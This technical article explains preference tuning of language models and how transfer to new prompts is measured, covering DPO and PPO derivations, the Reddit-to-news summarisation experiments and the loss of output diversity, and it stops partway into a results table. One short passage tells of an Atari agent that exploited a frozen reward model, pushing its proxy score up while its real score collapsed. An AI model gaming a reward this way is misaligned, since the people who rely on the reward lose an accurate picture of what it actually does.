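# Measuring whether preference-tuned behaviour transfers beyond the training prompts

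## Preference tuning, distribution shift and how transfer is scored

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments that one response to a prompt is better than another. The model is first pretrained to predict text from a huge collection of documents, after which it can continue almost any passage but is unreliable at answering questions or following instructions. Developers then tune it, usually by training it to imitate good answers before they apply preference tuning. Much of what people recognise as a chatbot's manner comes from this tuning.

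The judgments cover only a small part of what users later ask. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports using the same team's tuning recipe, with 2.1 million example answers followed by 150,000 preference pairs. About 30,000 of those pairs came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and many of the others concern mathematics or precisely worded instructions. Users may then give the finished model a medical record or a software tool, where nobody has judged its responses. Researchers reproduce this situation on a small scale by tuning a model on prompts from one distribution, the source, and scoring it on prompts from a different one, the target.

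### From example answers to a tuned model

The classic form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The SFT model then generates two responses to each prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. In newer work, a second language model often makes this choice. Each judgment gives a preference pair: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

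Next, the developers train an explicit reward model on the pairs. This is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect numbers with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

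Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, so it pushes the preferred response's reward above the rejected one's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, adding the same constant to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change it.

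Last comes the optimisation of the language model itself. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where the average runs over responses that the model itself now generates. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without that price the model could drift into responses that the reward model scores highly for no good reason. It could also settle on a single high-scoring answer.

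*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an Atari experiment in which the researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new player against it from scratch. The player's score according to the reward model rose, but its actual game score collapsed. A reward model has to be accurate on behaviour unlike anything in its training data, because optimisation pushes the player towards such behaviour.

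Two algorithms do most of this work in the experiments on transfer. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) has the model generate responses, scores them, and makes the better-than-expected ones more likely, in steps of limited size; a second network estimates what to expect. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops that second network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. In the notation of Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, response $i$ has the advantage

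$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \eta},$$

with $\eta$ a small number that prevents division by zero. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less so.

### DPO and the implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues used a short derivation to develop direct preference optimization (DPO), which requires neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

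Start from the penalised objective above, with any reward $r$. The model that maximises it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to 1. This is the maximum because the objective for a given prompt can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models agree.

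Computing $Z(x)$ directly would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply. Replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, and the part of the reward that survives is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. This is the implicit reward, and it takes the place of the reward model's score. Fitting it to the preference pairs means minimising the DPO loss:

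$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and tuning has raised the log probability of a good answer by 5 and lowered that of a bad answer by 5. Their implicit rewards are then 0.5 and −0.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the good answer a 73% chance of being preferred. Implicit rewards can only be compared between answers to the same prompt, because the derivation dropped a term that depends on the prompt.

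The two routes are equivalent at the optimum. With a finite set of pairs, however, an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained model can fit the training data equally well and still disagree on prompts outside it. Only experiments can show which is right more often on those prompts. The routes also differ in the responses they use for training. PPO and GRPO are online methods, which train on responses the model generates during training, while standard DPO is offline and trains on a fixed set of responses.

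### Prompt shift and response shift

Statisticians describe a dataset by the distribution that produced it. For inputs $x$ and labels $y$, the joint distribution is $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often each kind of input occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ is how the labels depend on the input. A test is in-distribution when both factors match the training data, as when one dataset is split at random. It is out-of-distribution when at least one factor differs. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule for labelling them stays the same. In a label shift, the rule changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. In a full shift, both the inputs and the rule change.

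Most transfer experiments on preference tuning aim for a covariate shift, in which the prompts change but the standard for a good response stays the same. Sometimes the standard changes too, because engineers, for example, may value different things in an answer than cooks do. A low target score can then mean that the standard changed, rather than that the tuned behaviour failed to transfer.

A reward model's input has two parts, a prompt and the responses to it, and either can change. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of change in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. For prompt shift, they trained on judgments about summaries of Reddit posts and tested on judgments about summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. For response shift, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a set of instructions with rated answers, and had a different model,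 LLaMA-3-8B, write new answers. The prompt-shift test also changed the responses, because a summary of a news article reads differently from a summary of a Reddit post. Response shift can happen without new users or subjects, because it arises during RLHF whenever the model's own responses move away from those the raters saw.

Translation separates the effect of changing prompts from that of changing responses more cleanly, though artificially. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model on English posts (the prompts) with pairs of English summaries (the responses), then translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred summary higher, was 72.3% with everything in English. Translating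 only the posts lowered it to 70.3%, translating only the summaries to 65.7%, and translating both to 64.4%. Since guessing yields 50%, translating the posts removed about a tenth of this reward model's advantage over chance, and translating the summaries removed about three tenths.

That apparent robustness to new prompts may arise because the reward model's scores barely depend on the prompt. When LeVine and colleagues replaced words at random until the prompts were nonsense, accuracy still fell less than they had expected, which suggests that the model was judging the summaries largely without regard to what they summarised. They tested one small reward model on one dataset, though, and the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

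### Unfamiliar to which stage of training?

"Out of distribution" is clear only if it specifies which distribution. Hupkes and colleagues treat a shift as a relation between two stages, and a test set can be far from the tuning data while still falling within the pretraining distribution. In this literature the phrase nearly always means different from the tuning data, and readers can't safely assume that it also means different from the pretraining data.

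News articles, the most common target in these experiments, show why. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched C4, a collection of 156 billion tokens of English web text that developers have used for pretraining. They name the CNN/Daily Mail summarisation dataset as an example of test material that can end up in such a collection because its makers built it from web pages. They counted exact matches for some other datasets and found that C4 contained 15.49% of the test summaries in XSum, which come from BBC news, and 24.88% of the short ones in TIFU, which come from Reddit. Newer models have been trained on at least as much news and Reddit text. Questions derived from Reddit make up 5.9% of the mix that Ettinger and colleagues used for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and tuning.

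For most models, nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the training data contained. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers and found a growing share of "assumed" shifts, where researchers take the test data to be new without checking. They attribute this to very large pretraining datasets, which are often not public. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes a similar point about foundation models generally: pretraining makes many target domains less unfamiliar, but it is unclear which ones it has covered. Testing a model on truly unfamiliar input therefore takes extra work. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then tested it on stories with typos.

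A model's scores can differ between domains even before preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues took two pretrained models that had had no tuning and asked a judge to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Llama-3.1-8B won 44.97% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 15.96% on news articles, while Olmo 3 7B won 41.78% and 39.14%. With the same prompts and judge, the gap between domains was therefore 29 points for Llama and less than 3 for Olmo. The pretraining data are an obvious possible cause, but the models also differ in other ways.

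A successful transfer test shows that judgments about one kind of prompt changed the model's behaviour on another kind. It does not show that the model can handle kinds of text it has never seen, since tuning may often only bring out an ability the model gained in pretraining. A developer who can afford judgments on only a few subjects but wants good behaviour on all of them still needs to know whether this transfer happens.

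### Four ways to score transfer

Transfer scores are usually calculated from win rates. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response, such as a summary written by a person. The judge is now mostly another language model, which also makes errors. In an invented example, a model has a win rate of 40% on source prompts and 20% on target prompts before tuning. Preference tuning on the source prompts alone produces model A, with win rates of 80% on source prompts and 50% on target prompts. A different method produces model B, with 50% and 45%.

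| Model (invented) | Source | Target | Generalisation gap | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 40 | 20 | 20 | – |
| A | 80 | 50 | 30 | 75% |
| B | 50 | 45 | 5 | 250% |

The absolute target score is the simplest measure. Model A scores 50 on the target, and someone who only wants to use a model there needs to know little else. But this score does not measure how much of the performance came from tuning, since a model that began at 50 and learned nothing would score the same. It also depends on the references, because it is easier to match a careless summary half the time than a good one.

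The generalisation gap is the source score minus the target score. Model A's gap is 30 points, but 20 of those existed before tuning and tuning added only 10, so the gap alone overstates the failure to transfer. The Llama figures above show that this happens in practice. The gap before tuning can also be negative. On questions from two Reddit forums, Karouzos and colleagues found that the untuned Llama scored 6.78 points higher on the target (cooking) than on the source (engineering).

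A reward model's accuracy can also fall on a new distribution because the highest attainable accuracy is lower there. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model trained on judgments of Reddit summaries, which was 75.8% accurate on Reddit pairs and 71.6% accurate on news pairs. Human raters agree less often on the news pairs, which lowers the best attainable accuracy. Kirk and colleagues therefore think it plausible that the reward model judges news summaries as well as it judges Reddit ones, relative to what is attainable.

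The retained gain corrects for the starting point. It is the improvement on target prompts divided by the improvement on source prompts:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\text{target}_{\text{tuned}} - \text{target}_{\text{untuned}}}{\text{source}_{\text{tuned}} - \text{source}_{\text{untuned}}}.$$

For model A this is $(50-20)/(80-40)$, or 75%, so tuning improved the target score three quarters as much as the source score. This result is much more favourable than the gap of 30, and it is a fairer measure of transfer.

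The ratio can also mislead when the source gain is small. Model B has the smaller gap and a retained gain of 250%, yet A is better on both source and target. B's retained gain is high because B improved so little on the source that almost any change on the target is large by comparison. A small source gain also makes the ratio noisy. With 500 independent prompts behind each win rate, sampling error alone gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points for A's retained gain and more than 80 for B's.

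Points near the top of the scale are also harder to gain than points in the middle. If tuning had raised the model's scores to 95 and 80, the retained gain would be 60/55, or 109%, which would imply better-than-perfect transfer. In log odds, the scale the Bradley-Terry model uses, it would be 83%. For model A the two scales give similar results (75% and 77%), so the choice matters mainly when scores are close to 0 or 100.

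Source and target scores may not move together during training. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the target score and the gap between source and target scores as separate measures, and notes that the relation between source and target performance can follow a straight line, a bent line or a V. A retained gain computed at one point in training may therefore be a poor predictor of the retained gain after a slightly longer or shorter run.

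The head-to-head win rate compares two models directly, without a reference. A judge picks between their responses to the same prompt, first on source prompts and then on target prompts. By this measure, the model whose win rate rises from source to target has generalised better. The win rate can reveal differences that the generalisation gap misses. Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with RLHF on instruction following and found about the same generalisation gap for both on AlpacaEval, a moderately different set of prompts, but RLHF's win rate over SFT rose by roughly 3.5 points from source to target.

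The comparison doesn't measure how good either model is on its own. If two models both write poor summaries of news articles, one of them still wins. A change in the win rate is also ambiguous, because one model may have improved or the other may have got worse. In the invented case, if the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, A would beat B in 80% of comparisons on the source prompts and 55% on the target prompts. B has "generalised better", but A is still the better choice for the target prompts.

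## From Reddit posts to news articles: the tests of 2020 to 2023

Most experiments on transfer copy a 2020 test in which OpenAI researchers tuned a model on judgments about summaries of Reddit posts, then had it summarise news articles. Both datasets came from an earlier project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which used Reddit posts and articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. That project tuned a separate model on each dataset, so it did not test transfer. Its models mostly copied sentences from the source text, and the raters liked this more than the researchers did.

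### OpenAI's test with human raters

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, began with about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of these posts concern relationships, so the source is narrow. Paid raters compared nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries. Disagreement between raters and researchers had hurt the 2019 project, so this time the researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the least accurate. In a check, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

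The researchers trained on Reddit and tested on news because copying the first three sentences of a news article already gives a very good summary, which leaves little for a tuned model to learn. The same method does badly on Reddit posts.

On the source, preference tuning worked. A preference-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the Reddit authors' own summaries in 61% of comparisons, while an SFT model ten times its size managed 43%. For the news articles the raters switched to scores from 1 to 7, because the transferred models wrote summaries about half as long as those of models trained on news, and head-to-head comparisons would have been hard to interpret. The main results were as follows, with B for billions of parameters:

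| Origin of the news summaries | Average length (characters) | Rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, 6.7B | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| Preference tuning on Reddit, 1.3B | 166 | 4.86 |
| Preference tuning on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 (11B), fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

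At the larger size, SFT on Reddit posts brought no visible benefit on news. The SFT model scored slightly below the pretrained model, though the pretrained model had the help of example summaries in its prompt. Preference tuning, still on Reddit posts alone, then raised the rating from 4.41 to 5.25. A model of the same size with SFT on news scored 5.40, so preference tuning on Reddit posts closed about 85% of the gap between the Reddit SFT model and the news SFT model.

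The ratings show that the preference-tuned model summarised news better than the supervised one, which is a narrower claim than Stiennon and colleagues' conclusion that models tuned on human feedback generalise much better than supervised ones. The preference-tuned model had also been better on Reddit, and its lead may simply have carried over. More effort also went into the preference data, which took thousands of hours of carefully supervised rating, whereas SFT imitated whatever summaries Reddit users had written under their own posts. The researchers did not have the resources to spend as many hours having people write good example summaries, so nobody knows how well SFT on such examples would have transferred.

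Length is another confound, because longer summaries can cover more and raters tend to reward coverage. The reward model was more biased towards length than people were. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B reward model scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, while human raters preferred it about 76% of the time. At 6.7B, differences in length explain about a third of the preference-tuned model's lead over SFT on Reddit posts.

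On news articles, the preference-tuned model's summaries were on average 48 characters longer than the SFT model's. When Stiennon and colleagues fitted a line to ratings against length for each model, an extra 100 characters went with a gain of 0.38 points for the SFT model and 0.87 for the preference-tuned one. At those rates, 48 characters would account for 0.18 to 0.42 points, or between a fifth and a half of the preference-tuned model's 0.84-point lead. At least half of the lead therefore seems to come from something other than length.

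The researchers also infer that the preference-tuned model would have scored higher with longer summaries. That is probably right, but the line can't reliably be extended far beyond the lengths of the model's actual summaries, which averaged 175 characters with a standard deviation of 30. At 300 characters, it predicts a rating of 6.3, higher than any in the table.

A rating close to that of the reference summaries is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems. The references are the "highlights" from the news sites, and raters scored them below the article's first three sentences, even after a correction for length (5.54 against 5.68). The researchers checked 143 of these comparisons by hand. In 20 of them, raters had scored the opening sentences higher by 3 points or more. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that the reader had seen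 the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article. Later studies still report win rates against these references, so a win may reflect a bad reference as much as a good summary.

The preference-tuned model did not get its rating by copying the article's opening. About 51% of the word pairs in its news summaries came from the article in the same order, compared with 69% for T5. The transferred models could also read only 512 tokens of each article, while the model with SFT on news could read 1,999. This may have made little difference, given how well the first three sentences did as a summary. The standard of judgment also changed slightly for news. The researchers told raters to care less about flowing sentences, because the references had started out as bullet points, and less about whether the summary served the same purpose as the original.

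The 6.7B reward model transferred well to news. On pairs of news summaries written by a model trained on news, it agreed with the raters 66.5% of the time, almost as often as two raters agreed with each other (66.9%). The 1.3B version agreed with the raters 62.4% of the time. On Reddit posts, the 6.7B model's agreement with raters was 69.7% for pairs written by the SFT model but only 62.3% for pairs written by the preference-tuned model. Changing the model that wrote the summaries therefore lowered agreement more than changing from Reddit to news did. This is probably because two summaries from the same tuned model are hard to rank, as the raters themselves agreed only about 60% of the time on those pairs.

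### New raters, new languages and a new algorithm

OpenAI then widened the range of prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned GPT-3 mainly on prompts from the company's customers and called the result InstructGPT. They measured transfer to new people most carefully. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. These new raters came from the same hiring firms, so the change of population was modest. The researchers also divided their training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The evidence for transfer to new kinds of prompt is anecdotal. More than 96% of the tuning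 data was in English, yet InstructGPT followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, where GPT-3 needed careful prompting. The researchers didn't count successes, and they chose the printed prompts to illustrate the behaviour. They also noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. The tuning data included small amounts of code and non-English text, so even a proper count would not have been a fully held-out evaluation.

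In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues repeated the Reddit-to-news test with GPT-4 as the judge instead of human raters. They had tuned two copies of one SFT model, a version of GPT-J, on the Reddit judgments, one with DPO and the other with PPO. They then gave both models news articles and asked GPT-4 to choose between each summary and the reference summary. GPT-4 got the same instructions as for Reddit, with "forum post" changed to "news article". They ran the test at two temperatures. Temperature sets how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 the model always chooses the most likely one.

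| Win rate against reference summaries | Reddit, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% | 23% |

DPO's lead over PPO grew from 4 points on Reddit posts to 10 on news articles, and its generalisation gap at temperature 0 was 25 points, compared with 31 for PPO. The lead also grew in log odds, from about 0.17 to 0.47, so the growth doesn't come from the choice of scale.

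Even so, this compares only two trained models, so the results may reflect those particular runs rather than the algorithms. PPO is prone to unstable training, as Rafailov and colleagues argue, and a better PPO run could have closed the gap. The results at the second temperature add little evidence because they come from the same two models and the same dataset. There is also sampling error. With 250 independent articles, for example, the standard error of the difference between 36% and 26% would be about 4 percentage points.

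The table also has no row for the SFT model, so readers can't calculate a retained gain or even tell whether preference tuning on Reddit posts helped with news at all. Both models lost most of the time to the references, which OpenAI's raters had rated below the article's first three sentences. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with human ones only on Reddit summaries.

The table does support the conclusion that DPO, which did better than PPO on the source, did no worse than PPO on the target. One might have expected PPO to be more robust, because it trains on additional Reddit posts without judgments and DPO doesn't. Rafailov and colleagues claim only "initial evidence" that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO, and they ask for a more comprehensive study. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with five preference-tuning methods.

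### Separating the reward model from reinforcement learning

From these experiments nobody could tell which stage of tuning was responsible for the transfer. Kirk and colleagues, who first released their study in October 2023, took the stages apart. For summarisation they used LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, together with the Reddit posts and judgments that OpenAI had collected. They compared three ways of producing a summary:

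- SFT, in which the model imitates the Reddit authors' summaries.
- PPO, which starts from the SFT model and trains it against a reward model.
- Best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

They chose their training settings using only Reddit data, as a developer with no examples from the target domain would have to. GPT-4 compared each summary with the reference summary, and its judgments agreed with those of human raters on 69% to 74% of a small sample.

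Best-of-16 takes too much compute for everyday use because every answer requires 16 attempts. It is useful here as a control because it uses the same kind of reward model as PPO but leaves the SFT model's weights unchanged. If best-of-16 and PPO both differ from SFT in the same way, the reward model is enough to explain the difference. If only PPO differs, the cause is the reinforcement learning, either the way it changes the model or how much it changes it.

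The difference in distance is large. The KL divergence between best-of-$N$ and the model it samples from has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N = 16$ this is about 1.8. The final PPO models of Stiennon and colleagues had reached 14 and 18.

In summarisation, best-of-16 had the highest win rate on both Reddit and news, followed by PPO and then SFT. All three did worse on news, with similar generalisation gaps. Tuning with a reward model thus produced better news summaries but didn't make the model less sensitive to the change of subject. This fits the OpenAI result and suggests that OpenAI's preference-tuned model did better on news because it was a better summariser overall.

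Models with similar gaps aren't necessarily equally robust, however. If one model's win rate falls from 50% to 30% and another's falls from 30% to 10%, both have a gap of 20 points, but the first keeps three fifths of its wins and the second only a third. Kirk and colleagues also did not report scores for the pretrained model, so the retained gain is unknown.

The best-of-16 result also indicates where the loss arose. Its summaries depend on the candidates that the SFT model writes and the reward model's choice among them. If both had got worse on news, the losses should have compounded and best-of-16 should have had a larger gap than SFT. The gaps were the same, which suggests that the candidates were the cause. The reward model was about 4 points less accurate on news pairs, but agreement between human raters fell by a matching amount, from roughly 70% to 66%. Kirk and colleagues therefore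 attribute the whole drop to the SFT model's weaker news summaries.

They also tested milder shifts within Reddit, using five sizes of OPT, an older family of models. One set of models was trained on posts from the relationships forum and tested on posts from all the others, another was trained on short posts and tested on long ones, and a third was trained on posts with a more negative tone and tested on more positive ones. For SFT models, the changes of forum and tone made almost no difference, but longer posts lowered the scores. At the largest size, the methods ranked in the same order as with LLaMA. They scored these experiments with a separate reward model, but it had been trained on the same judgments as the reward models used for PPO and best-of-N, so any shared bias would have favoured those two methods over SFT.

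Instruction following gave a different picture. Here Kirk and colleagues took ready-made LLaMA 7B models from AlpacaFarm, a project that studies training on preferences. The source prompts were instructions that a language model had generated from a few seed examples. For the target they used two sets:

- AlpacaEval is a mixture of instructions from several public datasets. One of these is the original version of the recipe behind the source prompts, so the shift is mild.
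- Sequential Instructions is a set that the researchers made themselves by having an OpenAI model write tasks with several connected steps. One task, for example, is to sort five emotions into two categories and then explain why each belongs where it does.

PPO had the highest win rate on all three sets, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT. In summarisation, best-of-16 had beaten PPO, and Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why the order reversed. The three methods had about the same generalisation gap on AlpacaEval, but on Sequential Instructions PPO's gap was much smaller than SFT's.

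PPO's head-to-head win rate over SFT rose by about 3.5 points, a change that the gap on AlpacaEval did not show. The same rise appeared with best-of-16, which involves no reinforcement learning, so the reward model alone could account for a shift of this size. Chance could also account for some of it. If each set had 500 independent prompts and SFT won about a quarter of the comparisons, the difference between two win rates would have a standard error of nearly 3 points.

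Kirk and colleagues write in their abstract that RLHF generalises better than SFT, particularly as the shift grows. In the discussion, however, they call the results mixed and describe RLHF as similar to or slightly worse than SFT on the easier shifts. The evidence that RLHF's advantage grows with the shift comes mainly from one dataset, Sequential Instructions, whose tasks have several steps and so also call for longer answers. Kirk and colleagues mention that PPO models tend to write longer answers. An SFT model that stops after the first step would lose on such tasks even if nothing about them were unfamiliar. A version of the test that held answer length fixed could settle whether the advantage comes from the shift or from length.

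They do point to two possible reasons for a real advantage, though the study tested neither. The first comes from research on reinforcement learning outside language. A model that only imitates demonstrations learns what to do in the situations the demonstrator reached, whereas a model that acts and receives a score also gets feedback in situations its own mistakes lead to. The second is a hypothesis of the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg. SFT pushes a model to reproduce the example answer even when nothing in its pretraining supports it, and this may teach the model to make things up. Reinforcement learning works with answers the model produced itself, so it exerts less of this pressure.

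### The loss of output diversity

Kirk and colleagues also found a loss of variety in the summaries. They had each summarisation model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, at temperature 1, and measured how much the 16 summaries of a post differed. One measure counts distinct words and short phrases, with a correction for length. A second converts each summary into a vector that represents its meaning, then takes 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors. A third counts how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another.

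PPO's summaries of a given post were far more alike than SFT's on the first two measures, but there was no meaningful difference on the third. For the largest OPT models, the score for distinct phrases was 0.79 after SFT and 0.07 after PPO, and the score for meaning was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after PPO. A user who asked the PPO model for 16 summaries would in effect get one summary with small variations.

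The researchers also took one summary from each of many different posts and measured how varied the collection was. SFT's summaries were still slightly more varied than PPO's, which suggests that PPO had pushed the model towards a single style regardless of the post. Best-of-16 was about as varied as SFT on the first two measures, so something in the reinforcement learning must contribute to the loss of variety, in addition to the reward model's preferences.

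*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) offers a mathematical reason. Take the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and suppose that raters prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability $p$. With Bradley-Terry rewards, tuning multiplies the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right) = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

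Kirk and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$. If 60% of raters prefer one of two wordings, the optimum multiplies its odds over the other by $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, so the wording that 40% of raters prefer almost disappears. DPO aims at the same optimum, so the argument applies to it too.

By this reasoning, a heavier penalty should preserve variety, since the factor is only 1.5 at $\beta = 1$. Stiennon and colleagues had included the penalty partly for that purpose. But when Kirk and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1, heavier penalties generally lowered both the win rate and the variety of summaries for a given post. Kirk and colleagues didn't explain this result. Perhaps those training runs ended far from the optimum that the formula describes. If so, the formula can't fully explain the collapse at $\beta = 0.05$ either.

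SFT can also narrow a model's answers before preference tuning begins. In the models that *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) examined, responses to the same prompt were already close to paraphrases after SFT, with an average cosine similarity above 0.7 for most prompts. Kirk and colleagues took SFT as their starting point, so their figures leave out any variety already lost during SFT. Their finding also applies only to summaries. Early trials with the instruction-following models showed no meaningful differences, possibly because the measures suit short texts better than long ones.

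Some of the lost variety may have consisted of bad answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) took quality into account when measuring diversity on open-ended programming tasks. Preference-tuned models varied less in wording and syntax than SFT or pretrained models, but their programs varied more in what they did, mainly because more of them were valid. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a comparison of diversity studies, cites work by Sorensen and colleagues that found the opposite on tasks with many correct answers, where tuned models covered fewer of those answers.

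Someone who wants one good summary of an article loses nothing if a model's 16 summaries are all good but nearly identical. Kirk and colleagues suggest SFT instead for writing stories, for generating varied attacks to test another model's safety, and for methods that sample many answers and keep the best. Best-of-16 is one such method, and it would have little to choose from if a PPO model supplied the candidates.

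## Five preference-tuning methods after a change of subject

Karouzos and colleagues extended the Reddit-to-news comparison of DPO and PPO to five preference-tuning methods and reported scores from before preference tuning, which the 2023 version lacked. They also added a test of how well models tuned on engineering questions answer cooking questions, and another of whether models refuse harmful requests.

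They started from two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo 3 7B. The standard recipe, which they call source-only, is SFT followed by preference tuning, both on source data. For summarisation, this meant about 92,000 of the Reddit judgments OpenAI had collected. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then compared each output with a human-written reference, with the two in random order. For forum questions, the reference was the answer people had preferred.

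### How KTO, ORPO and GRPO work

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for data in which each response has only a label, desirable or undesirable. It uses the same implicit reward $\hat r(x,y)$ as DPO, but DPO compares a good answer with a bad answer to the same prompt, while KTO compares every answer with a common benchmark $z_0$, the average KL divergence from the reference model:

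$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\beta z_0\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,}\\ 1-\sigma\big(\beta z_0-\hat r(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimization) needs pairs but no reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, added a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss, so that one stage of training does both jobs:

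$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{1-\pi_\theta}.$$

GRPO is a version of PPO that drops the value network. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* to train on mathematics with fewer computing resources, and they also saw some improvement outside the training domain. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, PPO and GRPO train against an explicit reward model fitted to the source pairs, while DPO, KTO and ORPO do not use one.

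### Llama on news articles

These are the win rates for every Llama model tuned on Reddit data alone. The last column gives the retained gain, calculated from the untuned model's scores.

| Training on Reddit data | Reddit | News | Gap | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | – |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 138% |
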